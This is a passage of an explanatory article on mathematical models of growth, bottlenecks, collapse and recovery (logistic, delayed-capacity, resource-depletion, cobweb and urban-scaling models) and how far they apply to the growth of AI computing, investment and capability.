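# Repeated Bottlenecks, Collapses and Recoveries in Models of Accelerating AI

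## What does collapse and recovery mean in a model of AI growth?

Models of accelerating AI describe how some measure of the technology, such as the ability of the best systems or the computing power in use, grows when its growth feeds back into further growth. Most of these models show smooth growth, but in a smaller group, growth meets a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the whole process because nobody can increase it as fast as the rest. The measure then collapses until an innovation, a correction or new investment sets it rising again. A collapse here means a large and lasting fall in a named quantity, and a recovery means its return to the old peak or beyond. Researchers built most models of collapse and recovery for populations, cities or markets, and applying them to AI relies on analogy.

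Suppose AI companies double their orders for chips every year because each generation of models earns more than the last, but the electricity supply cannot grow that fast. Eventually new chips sit in warehouses, unused for lack of power. Revenue falls short of what lenders expected, the lenders withdraw, and orders drop by two thirds. Three years later, engineers find a way to train models on a tenth of the electricity. Orders pass their old peak and keep doubling until another bottleneck limits them, perhaps a shortage of memory. In this example, orders for new chips collapsed and recovered, while the chips already in place kept running and the best model remained as capable as before the crash.

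### The basic growth law

Economists have long used a simple equation for the growth of ideas, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes it as the standard starting point for AI that helps to improve AI:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is its gain per unit of time, and k is a positive constant that sets the pace. The exponent r measures the strength of the feedback, with each doubling of A multiplying the gain by 2^r. If r is below 0, the gain shrinks as A rises. If r is 0, the gain is constant and growth is linear. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but its percentage rate falls over time. If r is 1, the percentage rate is constant, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises.

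With A starting at 1 and k at 0.1 per year, all four cases below initially grow at 10% a year, so they differ little early on.

| r | A after 5 years | A after 9 years | A after 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| ½ (quadratic) | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 (exponential) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 (hyperbolic) | 2.00 | 10 | 100 |

In the last row, the first doubling takes five years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These intervals add up to ten years, so the equation gives an infinite A at year ten. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity, and this equation has one whenever r is above 1. Growth is superexponential if its percentage rate keeps rising until it overtakes every exponential. Such growth can occur without a singularity, as Ord points out, because A stays finite at every date if the yearly gain is proportional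 to A × log(A).

Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and reads the date when the model reaches it as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares it to the infinite values in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of where a theory applies without undermining its success elsewhere. A singularity in a growth model is therefore a reason to expect a change of regime, but it doesn't show whether the new regime will be slower growth, a standstill or a crash.

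### Carrying capacity and the S-curve

The best-known way to add a limit is to subtract a term that is negligible while A is small and dominates once A is large:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the level that current resources, markets or methods can sustain. If K is 100 and k is 0.5 per year, then when A is 1 it grows at almost 50% a year, and the data can't be distinguished from an exponential. When A reaches 50, the growth rate has halved to 25%. This is the inflection point, where the yearly gain peaks. At 90, growth is down to 5% a year, and A then approaches 100 without reaching it. The result is the logistic curve, or S-curve.

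Carrying capacity can change. Sandberg recounts a population model in which carrying capacity rises with technology, while technology grows in proportion to both population and its own level. Carrying capacity then rises so fast that growth becomes hyperbolic instead of following an S-curve. A falling carrying capacity matters more here. If A is 90 and K drops from 100 to 40, the same equation makes A shrink, at first by more than 60% a year, and settle towards 40. If K then rises to 200, A recovers and grows to a new peak.

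That is about the simplest collapse and recovery possible, but it required changing K twice from outside the equation. Neither equation can produce a collapse and recovery on its own. In each, the rate of change of A depends only on A, and a quantity that falls through some level and later rises through it again would need two different rates of change at that level. Ord mentions in a footnote that richer equations allow a trajectory to dip before it takes off. Delay is one feature that can produce such a dip, since it can let growth continue past the carrying capacity before any correction takes effect (overshoot).

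People have been bad at estimating K, the level at which an S-curve flattens. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind long-range AI forecasts, gives the example of Theodore Modis, a forecaster who fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005. He expected the share of users to settle at around 72%, though he offered the figure as notional. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. K is easier to estimate for a percentage of the population, which has a known maximum, than for the ability of AI systems, which has no obvious one.

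### Four shapes that look alike at the start

Writers on AI often use "hitting a wall" for four different things.

Slower growth means that the percentage rate drops while the quantity keeps rising, for example by 50% one year and 20% the next. A plateau means that the quantity stops rising and stays near its ceiling. Stacked S-curves are a series of plateaus, each ended by a new method with a higher ceiling. A collapse with recovery is the only one of the four in which the quantity drops well below a level it had already reached, stays there for some time, and then climbs back. When growth first weakens, all four look the same, and an observer who has only growth rates may mistake any one for another.

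Stacked S-curves are the easiest pattern to mistake for repeated collapse, because both alternate between limits and breakthroughs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his case for a coming singularity on them. As Fisher and Severini summarise his argument, each technology levels off, its successor climbs more steeply, and together they produce steady exponential growth. Kurzweil's curve therefore includes many bottlenecks but never falls.

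*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applies the same picture to recent AI and draws a gloomier conclusion. It models a language model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for "reasoning", the training that makes a model work through a problem step by step. It also proves that a simplified product of k such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection point, where x is time. The growth rate then falls as each component levels off, and after the last one the product is flat. Growth from a fixed set of components therefore slows in stages, and exponential growth continues only if new components keep being added.

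Ge and colleagues' work has held up poorly as a forecast. They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The fit put the inflection point at June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so only one more doubling was possible. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded from evaluations of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Rapid improvement 17 months after the supposed inflection point is hard to reconcile with a curve that had one doubling left. Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to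 show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Even if their fit had been right, it would have implied a plateau, with no loss of ability.

### Which quantity falls

"AI collapses" is not a complete claim until it names a quantity. At least five are in play:

- the ability of the best existing system, whoever holds it;
- the ability that people can actually use, which drops if a company withdraws a model or prices it out of reach, even though the model still exists;
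- the stock of computing hardware, or the rate at which companies add to it;
- investment in AI, or customers' demand for it;
- the number of research ideas that people are actively pursuing.

Some of these quantities are stocks and others are flows, which fall far more easily. Investment is a flow and can halve in a quarter. A stock of chips shrinks only as chips wear out or owners switch them off, and the ability of the best system shrinks only if people lose or abandon that system and cannot rebuild it.

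One measure of AI growth can fall while another rises, as happened in 2022 and 2023. Private investment in AI worldwide fell from $125.4 billion in 2021 to $91.9 billion in 2022, a drop of 26.7%, according to Stanford University figures reported in Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* (2023). AIwire (2024) reported a further decline of about 7% in 2023, to $95.99 billion. Stanford evidently revised the 2022 figure upwards between the two reports, so the percentages are more reliable than the dollar amounts. Over the same period, the best systems improved quickly. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) records a gain of 15 percentage points in one year on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the first language model to match human performance on it. Twice as many new large language models were released in 2023 as in the year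 before.

Part of the explanation may be what the money was for. Total corporate investment, a wider measure, fell by about 20% in 2023, and mergers and acquisitions fell most, by 31.2% (Gizmodo, 2024). A merger changes who owns a laboratory but does not involve training models. It is debatable whether a two-year decline of this size counts as a collapse of investment. It is either no evidence of a collapse in capability or evidence against one. The AI winters, when funding and interest fell further, are a harder test.

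A further difficulty is that ability has no agreed unit. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. Whether progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the choice of scale. Converting between such scales never turns a rise into a fall, but it can change how large a fall appears, so any claim that capability fell by a large amount has to specify the scale. For example, a player who drops from 2800 to 2400 loses a seventh of their rating, but their odds of beating a given opponent fall by nine tenths.

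Different AI abilities can change at different rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It cautioned that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up in the same way. An average over many skills could therefore hide a decline in one of them.

### Where the idea comes from

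The idea that accelerating technology might crash and restart is older than the present AI boom, and its early versions are mostly about whole civilisations. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) is a talk on alternatives to the singularity by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the term "technological singularity". In one scenario, the "Wheel of Time", natural catastrophes and the destructive power of human technology repeatedly reduce population and technology, which then recover. Vinge said that almost nothing is known about how deep such cycles would go or how long they would last, except that the worst of them could kill everyone.

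The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, reported that Vinge thought the Wheel of Time was the most probable of the scenarios. In his own text, Vinge says only that it is much more plausible than a peaceful "Golden Age", and he still considers the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

Another part of the talk, the "Age of Failed Dreams", is closer to AI. Programmers never learn to exploit ever faster hardware, and large software projects fail spectacularly. This software bottleneck weakens demand for better chips, so manufacturers slow their improvement schedules and hardware progress stalls, although no physical barrier prevents it from continuing. Vinge describes no recovery from this stall.

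Sandberg's survey distinguishes nine meanings of "technological singularity": accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a phase transition, a complexity disaster, an inflexion point and infinite progress. Collapse enters through the complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection increases both returns and instability until a crisis forces the system to behave differently. Sandberg includes two different bodies of work under this label. One, associated with the physicist Didier Sornette, fits population and financial data with curves that oscillate faster and faster as a critical date approaches, and concludes that no innovation of the familiar kind can prevent the end of the present era. The other is a model of urban growth in which innovations do postpone collapse, provided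 they keep coming at shorter and shorter intervals. Only in the urban model does innovation repeatedly prevent collapse, which is what people have in mind when they apply the idea to AI.

Fisher and Severini offer a simpler scheme, in words and inequalities, for technology as a whole. Bottlenecks multiplying faster than innovations lead to stagnation, innovations outpacing bottlenecks lead to a singularity, and the two keeping pace leads to a steady state. They count a future that alternates between fast and slow periods as a steady state. The scheme is useful for sorting opinions, but it cannot represent a collapse, because they explicitly assume that an innovation raises the level of technology while a new bottleneck leaves it unchanged. In their steady state, the speed of progress oscillates but the level never falls.

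## What makes a growth model fall and rise again?

Under the growth laws of the previous section, A has only one rate of change at each level, so it cannot rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. At a peak, its rate of change would be zero, and A would stay at that level instead of falling. The same holds for every continuous equation in which growth depends only on the quantity's present level, so choosing different constants cannot turn growth into a crash.

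The richer equations that Ord mentions avoid this limit by letting growth depend on the date as well as on A, or by setting A's acceleration instead of its rate of change. Dependence on the date can represent outside shocks, such as a war or an export ban. An equation for acceleration gives the system momentum, which is in effect a second quantity alongside A. A model can also avoid the limit if time moves in discrete steps, so that A jumps over levels without passing through them, or if growth depends on an earlier value of A. Any of these changes makes a fall possible, but none guarantees one.

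### Growth in steps

The simplest example is the logistic equation in discrete steps:

next x = x + r × x × (1 − x/K)

Here x is the present level, K is the carrying capacity, and r is the growth rate per step when x is far below K. Nothing adjusts between steps. With K at 100 and a starting level of 50, three values of r give very different histories.

| Step | r = 0.5 | r = 2.2 | r = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
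| 1 | 62.5 | 105.0 | 120.0 |
| 2 | 74.2 | 93.5 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 106.9 | 122.6 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 45.1 |
| 5 | 94.8 | 109.3 | 114.4 |
| 6 | 97.3 | 86.9 | 68.3 |
| 7 | 98.6 | 111.9 | 128.9 |
| 8 | 99.3 | 82.6 | 24.5 |

The left-hand column shows an ordinary S-curve. In the middle column, the swings widen until x alternates between about 116 and 75. This is a limit cycle, a regular oscillation that a system settles into and sustains without outside shocks. In the right-hand column, the swings are irregular, and x falls by four fifths in the last step.

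The threshold for persistent swings is r = 2. When x is close to K, each step multiplies the gap between them by 1 − r. If r is 0.5, a shortfall of 10 becomes a shortfall of about 5. If r is 1.5, it becomes an excess of about 5, so x overshoots but the swings die out. If r is 2.2, it becomes an excess of about 12, and the swings persist. Above r = 3, an overshoot can be so large that the next value is below zero, which means the population is extinct and cannot recover.

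In this model r is the growth rate multiplied by the time between corrections. If a quantity's unrestrained growth rate is 50% a year and corrections come once a year, r is 0.5. If growth speeds up to 280% a year and corrections still come once a year, r rises to 2.8. The previously smooth system then starts to crash, although its formula, ceiling and starting point are unchanged. Corrections about every two months would have kept it smooth. These numbers are invented and are not estimates for AI, but in general, if growth accelerates while the delay in correction stays fixed, more growth happens between corrections, and a stable system can become unstable.

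### A correction that arrives late

Jumps are not essential to this result. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2012), in *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity*, review population models that include a continuous one by the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson:

dN/dt = r × N(t) × (1 − N(t − τ)/K)

N is the population, and crowding today depends on what the population was a delay τ ago. Near the ceiling K, the outcome depends on r × τ, which is again the growth per delay. If r × τ is below about 0.37, N approaches K smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), N overshoots K and then settles. Above 1.57, the swings no longer die out, and close to that threshold each full cycle lasts about four delays.

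Accelerating growth, which one of the extensions in the same review allows for, makes a delayed limit more destabilizing. In the previous section's hyperbolic example, A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year. Without a limit, its growth rate would reach 100% a year at a level of 10 and 200% at a level of 20. If a ceiling is added whose effect arrives a year late, small deviations from it die out when the ceiling is at 10 but grow when it is at 20. A higher ceiling is less stable in this illustration because A is growing faster by the time it gets there.

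It also matters which term of the equation contains the delay. Ord considers a version in which growth today depends on the value of A one generation ago, where a generation is one round of AI improving AI. A fixed delay of this kind slows growth and rules out a singularity, but A never falls as long as the growth term stays positive. A delay can cause a fall only if it is in a term that reduces the quantity.

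### Systems that build or destroy their own capacity

In Hutchinson's equation the ceiling itself is fixed. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, let the growing population change it. Their main case, in which births exceed deaths and members compete, is:

dx/dt = x(t) − x(t)² / (a + b × x(t − τ))

The denominator is the carrying capacity. The constant a is the capacity that exists regardless of x, such as the resources that nature provides. Each unit of x changes the capacity by b after a delay of τ, adding capacity if b is positive and destroying it if b is negative. Crowding acts without delay. Time is measured in "growth times". One growth time is how long x would take to multiply by about 2.72 if nothing held it back.

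A long delay makes the behaviour easy to follow, because x settles at the current capacity before the capacity changes. Each plateau is then b times the previous plateau, plus a. The table uses settings from the 2009 paper, with x starting at 1 and a delay of 20 growth times in every case.

| a | b | Successive plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5, 3.25, 3.63, approaching 4 |
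| 3 | −0.66 | 2.34, 1.46, 2.04, 1.65, approaching 1.81 |
| 3 | −1.25 | 1.75, 0.81, 1.98, 0.52, 2.35, 0.06, 2.92, then extinction |

The full set of boundaries, for a capacity that starts out positive, is as follows:

- If b is at least 1, x rises without limit in steps that each last about one delay.
- If b is between 0 and 1, x moves in steps towards a/(1 − b) and never crosses it.
- If b is between −1 and 0, x alternates above and below that level, in shrinking swings.
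- If b is below −1 and the delay is shorter than a critical value τ₀, x oscillates around that level and settles.
- If b is below −1 and the delay is too long, the swings grow until x hits zero at a finite date.

The critical delay is

τ₀ = arccos(1/b) / √(b² − 1)

For b = −2, this limit on the delay is 2.094/1.732, or about 1.21 growth times. If x exceeds its resting level by 1%, crowding pushes it back immediately. The same excess also destroys capacity, which pushes x back twice as hard, but only after the delay. The two effects work together when the delay is short, but when it is long, the stronger push arrives after x has already come down and drives it below its resting level. Stronger destruction lowers the limit, from 5.92 growth times at b = −1.1 to 0.36 at b = −5.

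The limit on the delay, measured in calendar time, shrinks as growth speeds up. With b at −2 and an unrestrained growth rate of 50% a year, compounded continuously, one growth time is two years and the limit is about 29 months. At 200% a year, the limit is about seven months.

The two papers differ on which delays produce lasting oscillations. In 2009, Yukalov and his co-authors found them only when the delay exactly equals τ₀, which no real system would maintain. In 2012, Yukalov and colleagues reported them for a range of delays, from τ₀ up to a second value that they could find only numerically, with extinction beyond it. Under the 2012 result, a lasting cycle of falls and recoveries is a realistic outcome of the equation.

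These paths rarely show a collapse followed by a full recovery, though. With b at −0.66, x drops 38% from its first plateau and never regains it, since each peak is lower than the one before. In a settled limit cycle, x returns to its old peak but does not pass it. In the last row of the table, x does recover to new highs, from 1.75 to 1.98 to 2.35 to 2.92, but each trough is deeper than the last. Once x passes 2.4, extinction is inevitable, because the capacity is zero one delay later. Yukalov and colleagues put the extinction at about 150 growth times. Within this main case, crashes followed by ever higher peaks therefore lead to extinction or, at best, a stable cycle.

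The equation can also produce a singularity. If b is negative and so much destruction has already occurred that the capacity starts below zero, the crowding term changes sign and speeds growth up. x then grows exponentially if the delay is short, and reaches infinity at a finite date if the delay is long. In 2009 the equation's creators admitted that a negative carrying capacity is hard to interpret. In 2012 they proposed reading the singularity as a boom that ends in a crash, by analogy with growth on borrowed money. But the equation doesn't describe what happens after x reaches infinity, so the crash comes from their interpretation, not from the mathematics. In another version, for a population that would shrink if left alone, x can fall, rise and fall again before it shoots upwards, which is the kind of path Ord mentions. That path also requires a negative capacity.

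The evidence for the model is thin. Yukalov and colleagues point out that published graphs of world urban population and of energy production look like their stepwise curves, but they leave quantitative tests to later work. Those graphs show growth in steps, so they don't support the regimes in which x crashes.

### Does AI build its capacity or use it up?

Because the sign of b matters so much, applying this model to AI requires asking how a larger AI industry affects the conditions for its own growth. Some effects are clearly positive. Revenue from one generation of models helps pay for the next data centre, and Ord lists ways AI could improve chip designs, chip manufacturing and training methods. Other effects could be negative. Data centres might turn local residents against further building, and a run of failed projects might make lenders cautious for years. Yukalov and colleagues give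 mismanaged firms as an example of a negative b.

For b to be negative, activity must reduce the total level that can be sustained, not just use existing capacity. A data centre that takes the last free connection to the electricity grid only uses capacity. It keeps others out, which the crowding term already covers, and the connection is free again if the data centre closes. Swings last only if each unit of activity eventually removes more than one unit of capacity.

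It is hard to think of an effect that strong on computing power. Investment is a better candidate, because heavy losses on one round of projects could deter lenders who would otherwise have supplied several times as much. b is more likely to be positive when the model describes the ability of the best systems, since better systems help researchers build their successors. The model then produces steps or a plateau, but no fall.

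Two simplifications limit the analogy. First, the model keeps b constant. Even for humanity, the sign of b is debatable. Yukalov and colleagues list fertiliser and fish farming among the advances that raised the Earth's capacity, but say soil erosion and accumulating pollution lower it. The balance could shift for AI too, for instance if cheap power ran out before better chips arrived. Second, capacity depends only on activity one delay ago, not on all earlier activity. When x falls, the lost capacity therefore comes back by itself, as grass does in an overgrazed field, whereas text that developers have already used for training does not become new again.

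### A resource that runs out

Even without a time delay, a second quantity can make a growth model fall. In the predator–prey equations of Lotka and Volterra, predators multiply while prey is plentiful, eat too much of it, and starve until the prey recovers. Both populations rise and fall indefinitely. The recovery depends on the predators dying without food and the prey growing back.

If either feature is missing, the outcome changes. The same 2012 review includes equations by Jacob and Monod for bacteria that live on a limited nutrient. As the nutrient runs out, the number of bacteria levels off and stays there because the equations contain no deaths. A depleted resource therefore leads to a plateau unless the growing quantity needs continual upkeep. In AI, chips in use need this upkeep, while a finished model or a published method needs almost none.

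The political scientist Rein Taagepera spent decades on models of world population, and three of them show which ingredient matters for a fall and recovery. *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) describes his 1976 model, in which more people produce more technology and more technology supports more people. The model has two quantities, but nothing reduces either of them, so neither falls. Both grow along nearly hyperbolic curves towards a singularity.

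His 1979 model adds a nonrenewable resource. Sandberg gives the equations, which imply a carrying capacity of

K = f × T^q × R/(R + C)

T is the level of technology, R is the remaining resource, and f, q and C are constants. Better technology raises K, while depletion lowers it, cutting it in half by the time R has fallen to C. Technology improves faster when the population is larger, up to a limit. How fast people use up R depends on their number and technology. Taagepera tried two versions of the model, one in which an advanced society recycles almost everything and one in which its resource use per person merely stops rising.

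The outcome depends on what happens first. If the resource runs low early, population levels off and then probably declines. If recycling begins or use per person stabilizes early enough, hyperbolic growth continues until another limit constrains it. If population becomes large while the resource is still abundant, growth becomes doubly exponential, which is very fast but never infinite. Taagepera noted that growth could switch from one mode to another very quickly.

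This model can produce a collapse, but because R never rises and T never falls, population can recover only if technology improves faster than the resource disappears. *A global model of population-resource interaction* (Badger, 2003) obtains a similar result, a collapse without a recovery, from just two equations. Fitted to twentieth-century data, they imply that population peaks and declines while resources bottom out, and that both then stabilise slightly above their lows.

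Taagepera's 2014 model lets technology raise the carrying capacity towards a fixed maximum and leaves out depletion. Population, technology and carrying capacity form a loop, but the capacity never shrinks, so a population that starts below it does not fall. The population approaches a ceiling of about 10.2 billion.

Taagepera estimated the reaction time of population growth at 22.9 years and linked it to the roughly 20 years before a newborn needs an adult's share of resources. His equations don't include this delay. If they did, growth per delay near the ceiling would be about 0.87 on Hutchinson's scale. That is well below the level that produces lasting swings, so population would overshoot and then settle.

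The 2014 model fits most estimates of world population since the year 400 to within 5%. Its largest errors are between 1200 and 1400, when the Black Death contributed to a fall from about 398 million people to 362 million. By 1500 the population had passed its old peak. This is the only clear fall and recovery in the series, and the model's equations do not produce it. The obvious explanation is an outside shock, but Taagepera wonders whether unusually fast growth before the plague made it worse by crowding people together. If so, a model with the right second quantity might have produced part of the fall without an outside shock.

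To apply the 1979 model to AI, one could let P, the population, stand for the computing power in use, T for the efficiency of AI methods, and R for a stock such as unused training data. The analogy leaves out a lot. Companies can copy a trained AI model as fast as they can find chips to run it, without the years a person takes to grow up. They can also replace one resource with another, which the equations can represent only as a general improvement in T. The 1979 model also omits investors, who may withdraw long before a resource runs out.

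### Prices and late supply

Kay Hamacher brought markets into the discussion of the singularity in a chapter of *The future of life and the future of our civilization*. Earlier singularity models by Hans Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil treat technology as a single aggregate and, as Sandberg summarises the criticism, ignore competition, coordination and the allocation of resources. Hamacher used a "cobweb" model, in which supply responds to price one period late. The quantity on sale now determines the price buyers will pay, and that price determines how much suppliers deliver in the next period.

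*Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) gives an example of a nearly saturated market, such as electronics. The price is 10 − 1.5 × ln(1 + q), where q is the quantity on sale, and suppliers then deliver half the price, minus 1. If q starts at 3.6 and nothing disturbs the market, the price is 7.71 and supply drops to 2.86. The shortage raises the price to 7.98, supply recovers to 2.99, and the price settles near 7.93. Each deviation from the resting point is less than a fifth of the one before. If suppliers reacted six times as strongly around the same resting point, each deviation would be about 13% larger than the last, so the market would swing more and more widely. The example is used to test a mathematical method and does not describe any real market.

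Caution changes the picture. In a version that *Inverse limits and statistical properties for chaotic implicitly defined economic models* (2011) analyses, suppliers move only a fraction α of the way towards the output that would maximise their profit. The paper assumes that the price is proportional to 1/q^β, so a larger β means that a given shortage raises the price more. Swings persist if

β > (2 − α)/α

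This requires β above 3 when α is 0.5, and above 9 when α is 0.2. The condition is equivalent to α × (1 + β) > 2, which matches the threshold r > 2 in the stepwise logistic model. In both models, the correction has to be more than twice the gap that prompted it.

Slow correction tends to cause swings when it means a long wait followed by a full response, but it dampens them when it means a small response in every period. A chip maker that commits to one enormous factory every few years is closer to the first case than one that adds a little capacity each quarter.

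The cobweb model can settle at a steady price, enter a limit cycle or become chaotic, depending on the supply and demand curves. In the chaotic case, small uncertainties about today's market grow exponentially, so nobody can forecast the market beyond a certain horizon, even with the correct equations. Sandberg reports that such a horizon became more likely as Hamacher varied the model to imitate one product replacing another.

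In this model, the price or the quantity sold in one period falls, and neither is a good measure of the ability of AI systems. The model also assumes fixed supply and demand curves, which *Economics from a Physicist's point of view* criticises because real curves keep changing. In AI they change quickly, since a new AI model can alter both what customers will pay and what the service costs to provide. With fixed curves, sales may swing but have no upward trend, so a lag in supply can explain a bust but not the long-run growth that resumes after it. Explaining that growth requires a model that also includes investment and innovation.

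## Does faster growth require ever more frequent breakthroughs?

The best-known model in which innovation repeatedly rescues a growing system describes cities. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) concluded that when innovation drives a city's population growth, the population eventually collapses unless major innovations arrive at ever shorter intervals. Their co-author Geoffrey West, a physicist, has since applied the argument to the world economy. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) connect it to AI in *Save 2050*, though they call it plausible but not established that AI and urban economies will approach a singularity in the same period.

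### What the city data show

Bettencourt and his co-authors compared the cities of one country at one date. For each city they took the population N and some quantity Y, such as total wages, and estimated the exponent b in

Y = Y0 × N^b

Y0 is a constant. A city with twice the population has twice as much of Y if b is 1, and more than twice as much if b is above 1.

| Quantity | Cities compared | b | Y when population doubles |
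|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331, United States, 2001 | 1.27 | × 2.41 |
| Serious crimes | 287, United States, 2003 | 1.16 | × 2.23 |
| Total wages | 361, United States, 2002 | 1.12 | × 2.17 |
| Jobs | 331, United States, 2001 | 1.01 | × 2.01 |
| Road surface | 29, Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | × 1.78 |
| Petrol stations | 318, United States, 2001 | 0.77 | × 1.71 |

The exponents for wealth and innovation cluster around 1.2, and those for infrastructure around 0.8. With these exponents, doubling a city's population raises output per person by 15% and cuts the infrastructure each person needs by 13%. The usual explanation for the higher exponents is that people in large cities meet more people, which spreads ideas and also disease (new AIDS cases had an exponent of 1.23). Walking speed also rises slightly with city size.

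The exponents summarized as "about 1.2" range from 1.08 for bank deposits to 1.34 for jobs in private research and development. Some individual estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the economic output of 196 European cities runs from 1.09 to 1.46.

### A threshold between growth and decline

To get from these comparisons to a growth law, Bettencourt and colleagues treated Y as the resources a city has to spend. Maintaining one resident costs R per unit of time, and adding one costs E. If the city spends everything on one or the other, then Y = R × N + E × dN/dt. Substituting Y0 × N^b for Y and rearranging gives

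dN/dt = (Y0/E) × N^b − (R/E) × N

The first term is what the city produces and the second is upkeep. If b is below 1, output per person falls as the city grows, until it only just covers upkeep. Growth then stops at a carrying capacity. If b is 1, growth is exponential. If b is above 1, output per person rises with size, so it covers upkeep only in a city larger than

N* = (R/Y0)^(1/(b − 1))

Above this threshold there is a surplus, the city grows, and the surplus per person grows with it. The result is a singularity after a time of

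−E/((b − 1) × R) × ln(1 − (R/Y0) × N^(1 − b))

where N is the starting size. Below the threshold there is a deficit. The city shrinks, output per person drops, and the deficit per person widens. A logistic system whose carrying capacity has fallen settles at the new, lower level, but here nothing stops the decline before zero.

Suppose b is 1.2 and R, E and Y0 are all 1, which puts the threshold at 1. A city of size 32 reaches the singularity after about 3.5 time units, and one of size 1,024 after about 1.4. If Y0 drops to 0.4 when the city's size is 32, perhaps because its main industry has failed, the threshold jumps to about 98 and the city starts to shrink by 20% per time unit. It falls to 16 after 2.8 time units and to 1 after 9.

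If an innovation restores Y0 to 1 when the city has collapsed to size 16, the city recovers to 32 within 0.8 time units and keeps growing. The later the innovation comes, the higher it must raise Y0 to reverse the decline. Y0 must exceed 0.50 at size 32, 0.57 at size 16 and 0.76 at size 4.

### Why the intervals shrink

Resources are finite, so no city reaches the singularity. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that if conditions stay the same, a shortage of resources eventually pushes the city below its threshold. A major innovation prevents this by changing Y0, R and E, and a new cycle begins from the city's current size. Well above the threshold, the time to the singularity is proportional to 1/N^(b − 1), so a cycle that starts from a larger city must be shorter. When b is 1.2, growth by a factor of 32 halves the time to the singularity.

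The length of a cycle can be estimated from the ratio E/R, if that ratio is interpreted as the time a person needs to become productive, about 20 years. For a city of a million people, this gives a cycle of about 50 years if the exponent b is roughly 1.1, but only about six years if b is 1.2. The model therefore gives little information about actual dates unless b is known very precisely.

The paper's only direct check on the cycles is the population history of New York. The city went through successively shorter periods of superexponential growth, separated by brief slowdowns, and the model fits these periods well with b = 1.09. But the drops in this comparison are in the city's growth rate, so the data support the shortening cycles but not the collapse.

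The equation doesn't produce the collapse either, because it has no term for a resource that runs out, and with fixed constants a city above its threshold stays above it. Both the shortage and the innovation that ends it come from outside the equation, like the two changes of carrying capacity in the first section's example.

Restarting from a larger size doesn't delay the singularity either. The city that starts at 32 takes about 2.0 time units to reach 1,024 and has 1.4 left from there, so the singularity is still 3.5 from the start. Only a change in the constants can move it. Doubling Y0 at size 1,024, which makes the city more productive, cuts the remaining time from 1.4 to 0.7, while doubling E, the resources needed to add a resident, extends it to 2.9. For the cycles to work as Bettencourt and his colleagues describe, an innovation has to remove a shortage that the equation leaves out,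 and growth has to restart at a slower pace. The slowdowns in New York are consistent with that.

### West's replies

In *Geoffrey West on Scaling, Open-Ended Growth, and Accelerating Crisis/Innovation Cycles*, a 2020 podcast interview from the Santa Fe Institute, West argues that each innovation is only a stopgap and that the next must come sooner. He compares society to someone who has to keep jumping from one accelerating treadmill to another that accelerates faster. Eventually people would need something as important as the internet every eight months, then every six, which he considers absurd. Predictions of collapse have a poor record, and ever since Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population would outrun food, critics have answered that people innovate. West accepts this and says his theory already includes innovation.

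He also concedes that the model leaves a lot out, including the long-term effects of the internet and any unexpected social movement. He defends it as a coarse model that agrees with an enormous amount of data. He thinks the most likely way out is social, because an innovation need not be a technology, and a society might keep having new ideas without growing. He says nobody knows whether that is possible.

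According to a summary by the podcast If I'm Really Honest (2026), West still holds that innovation postpones collapse and makes later crises arrive faster, and he distinguishes this mathematical singularity from popular stories about AI. The physicist Sean Carroll took a more hopeful message from a lecture West gave in 2024. In *The coming transition in how humanity lives*, Carroll (2024) understood West to mean that continual innovation can avoid the singularity, and that past shifts from one growth curve to another show that people have managed this before. Carroll was also impressed by West's data on how quickly people adopt new technologies, which he found more objective than counts of inventions. Faster adoption is evidence that change is speeding up, but not that a pause in innovation would cause a collapse.

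### Do individual cities follow the curve?

The growth equation describes one city over time, but its exponent comes from comparing many cities at one date. This works only if small cities come to resemble today's large cities as they grow.

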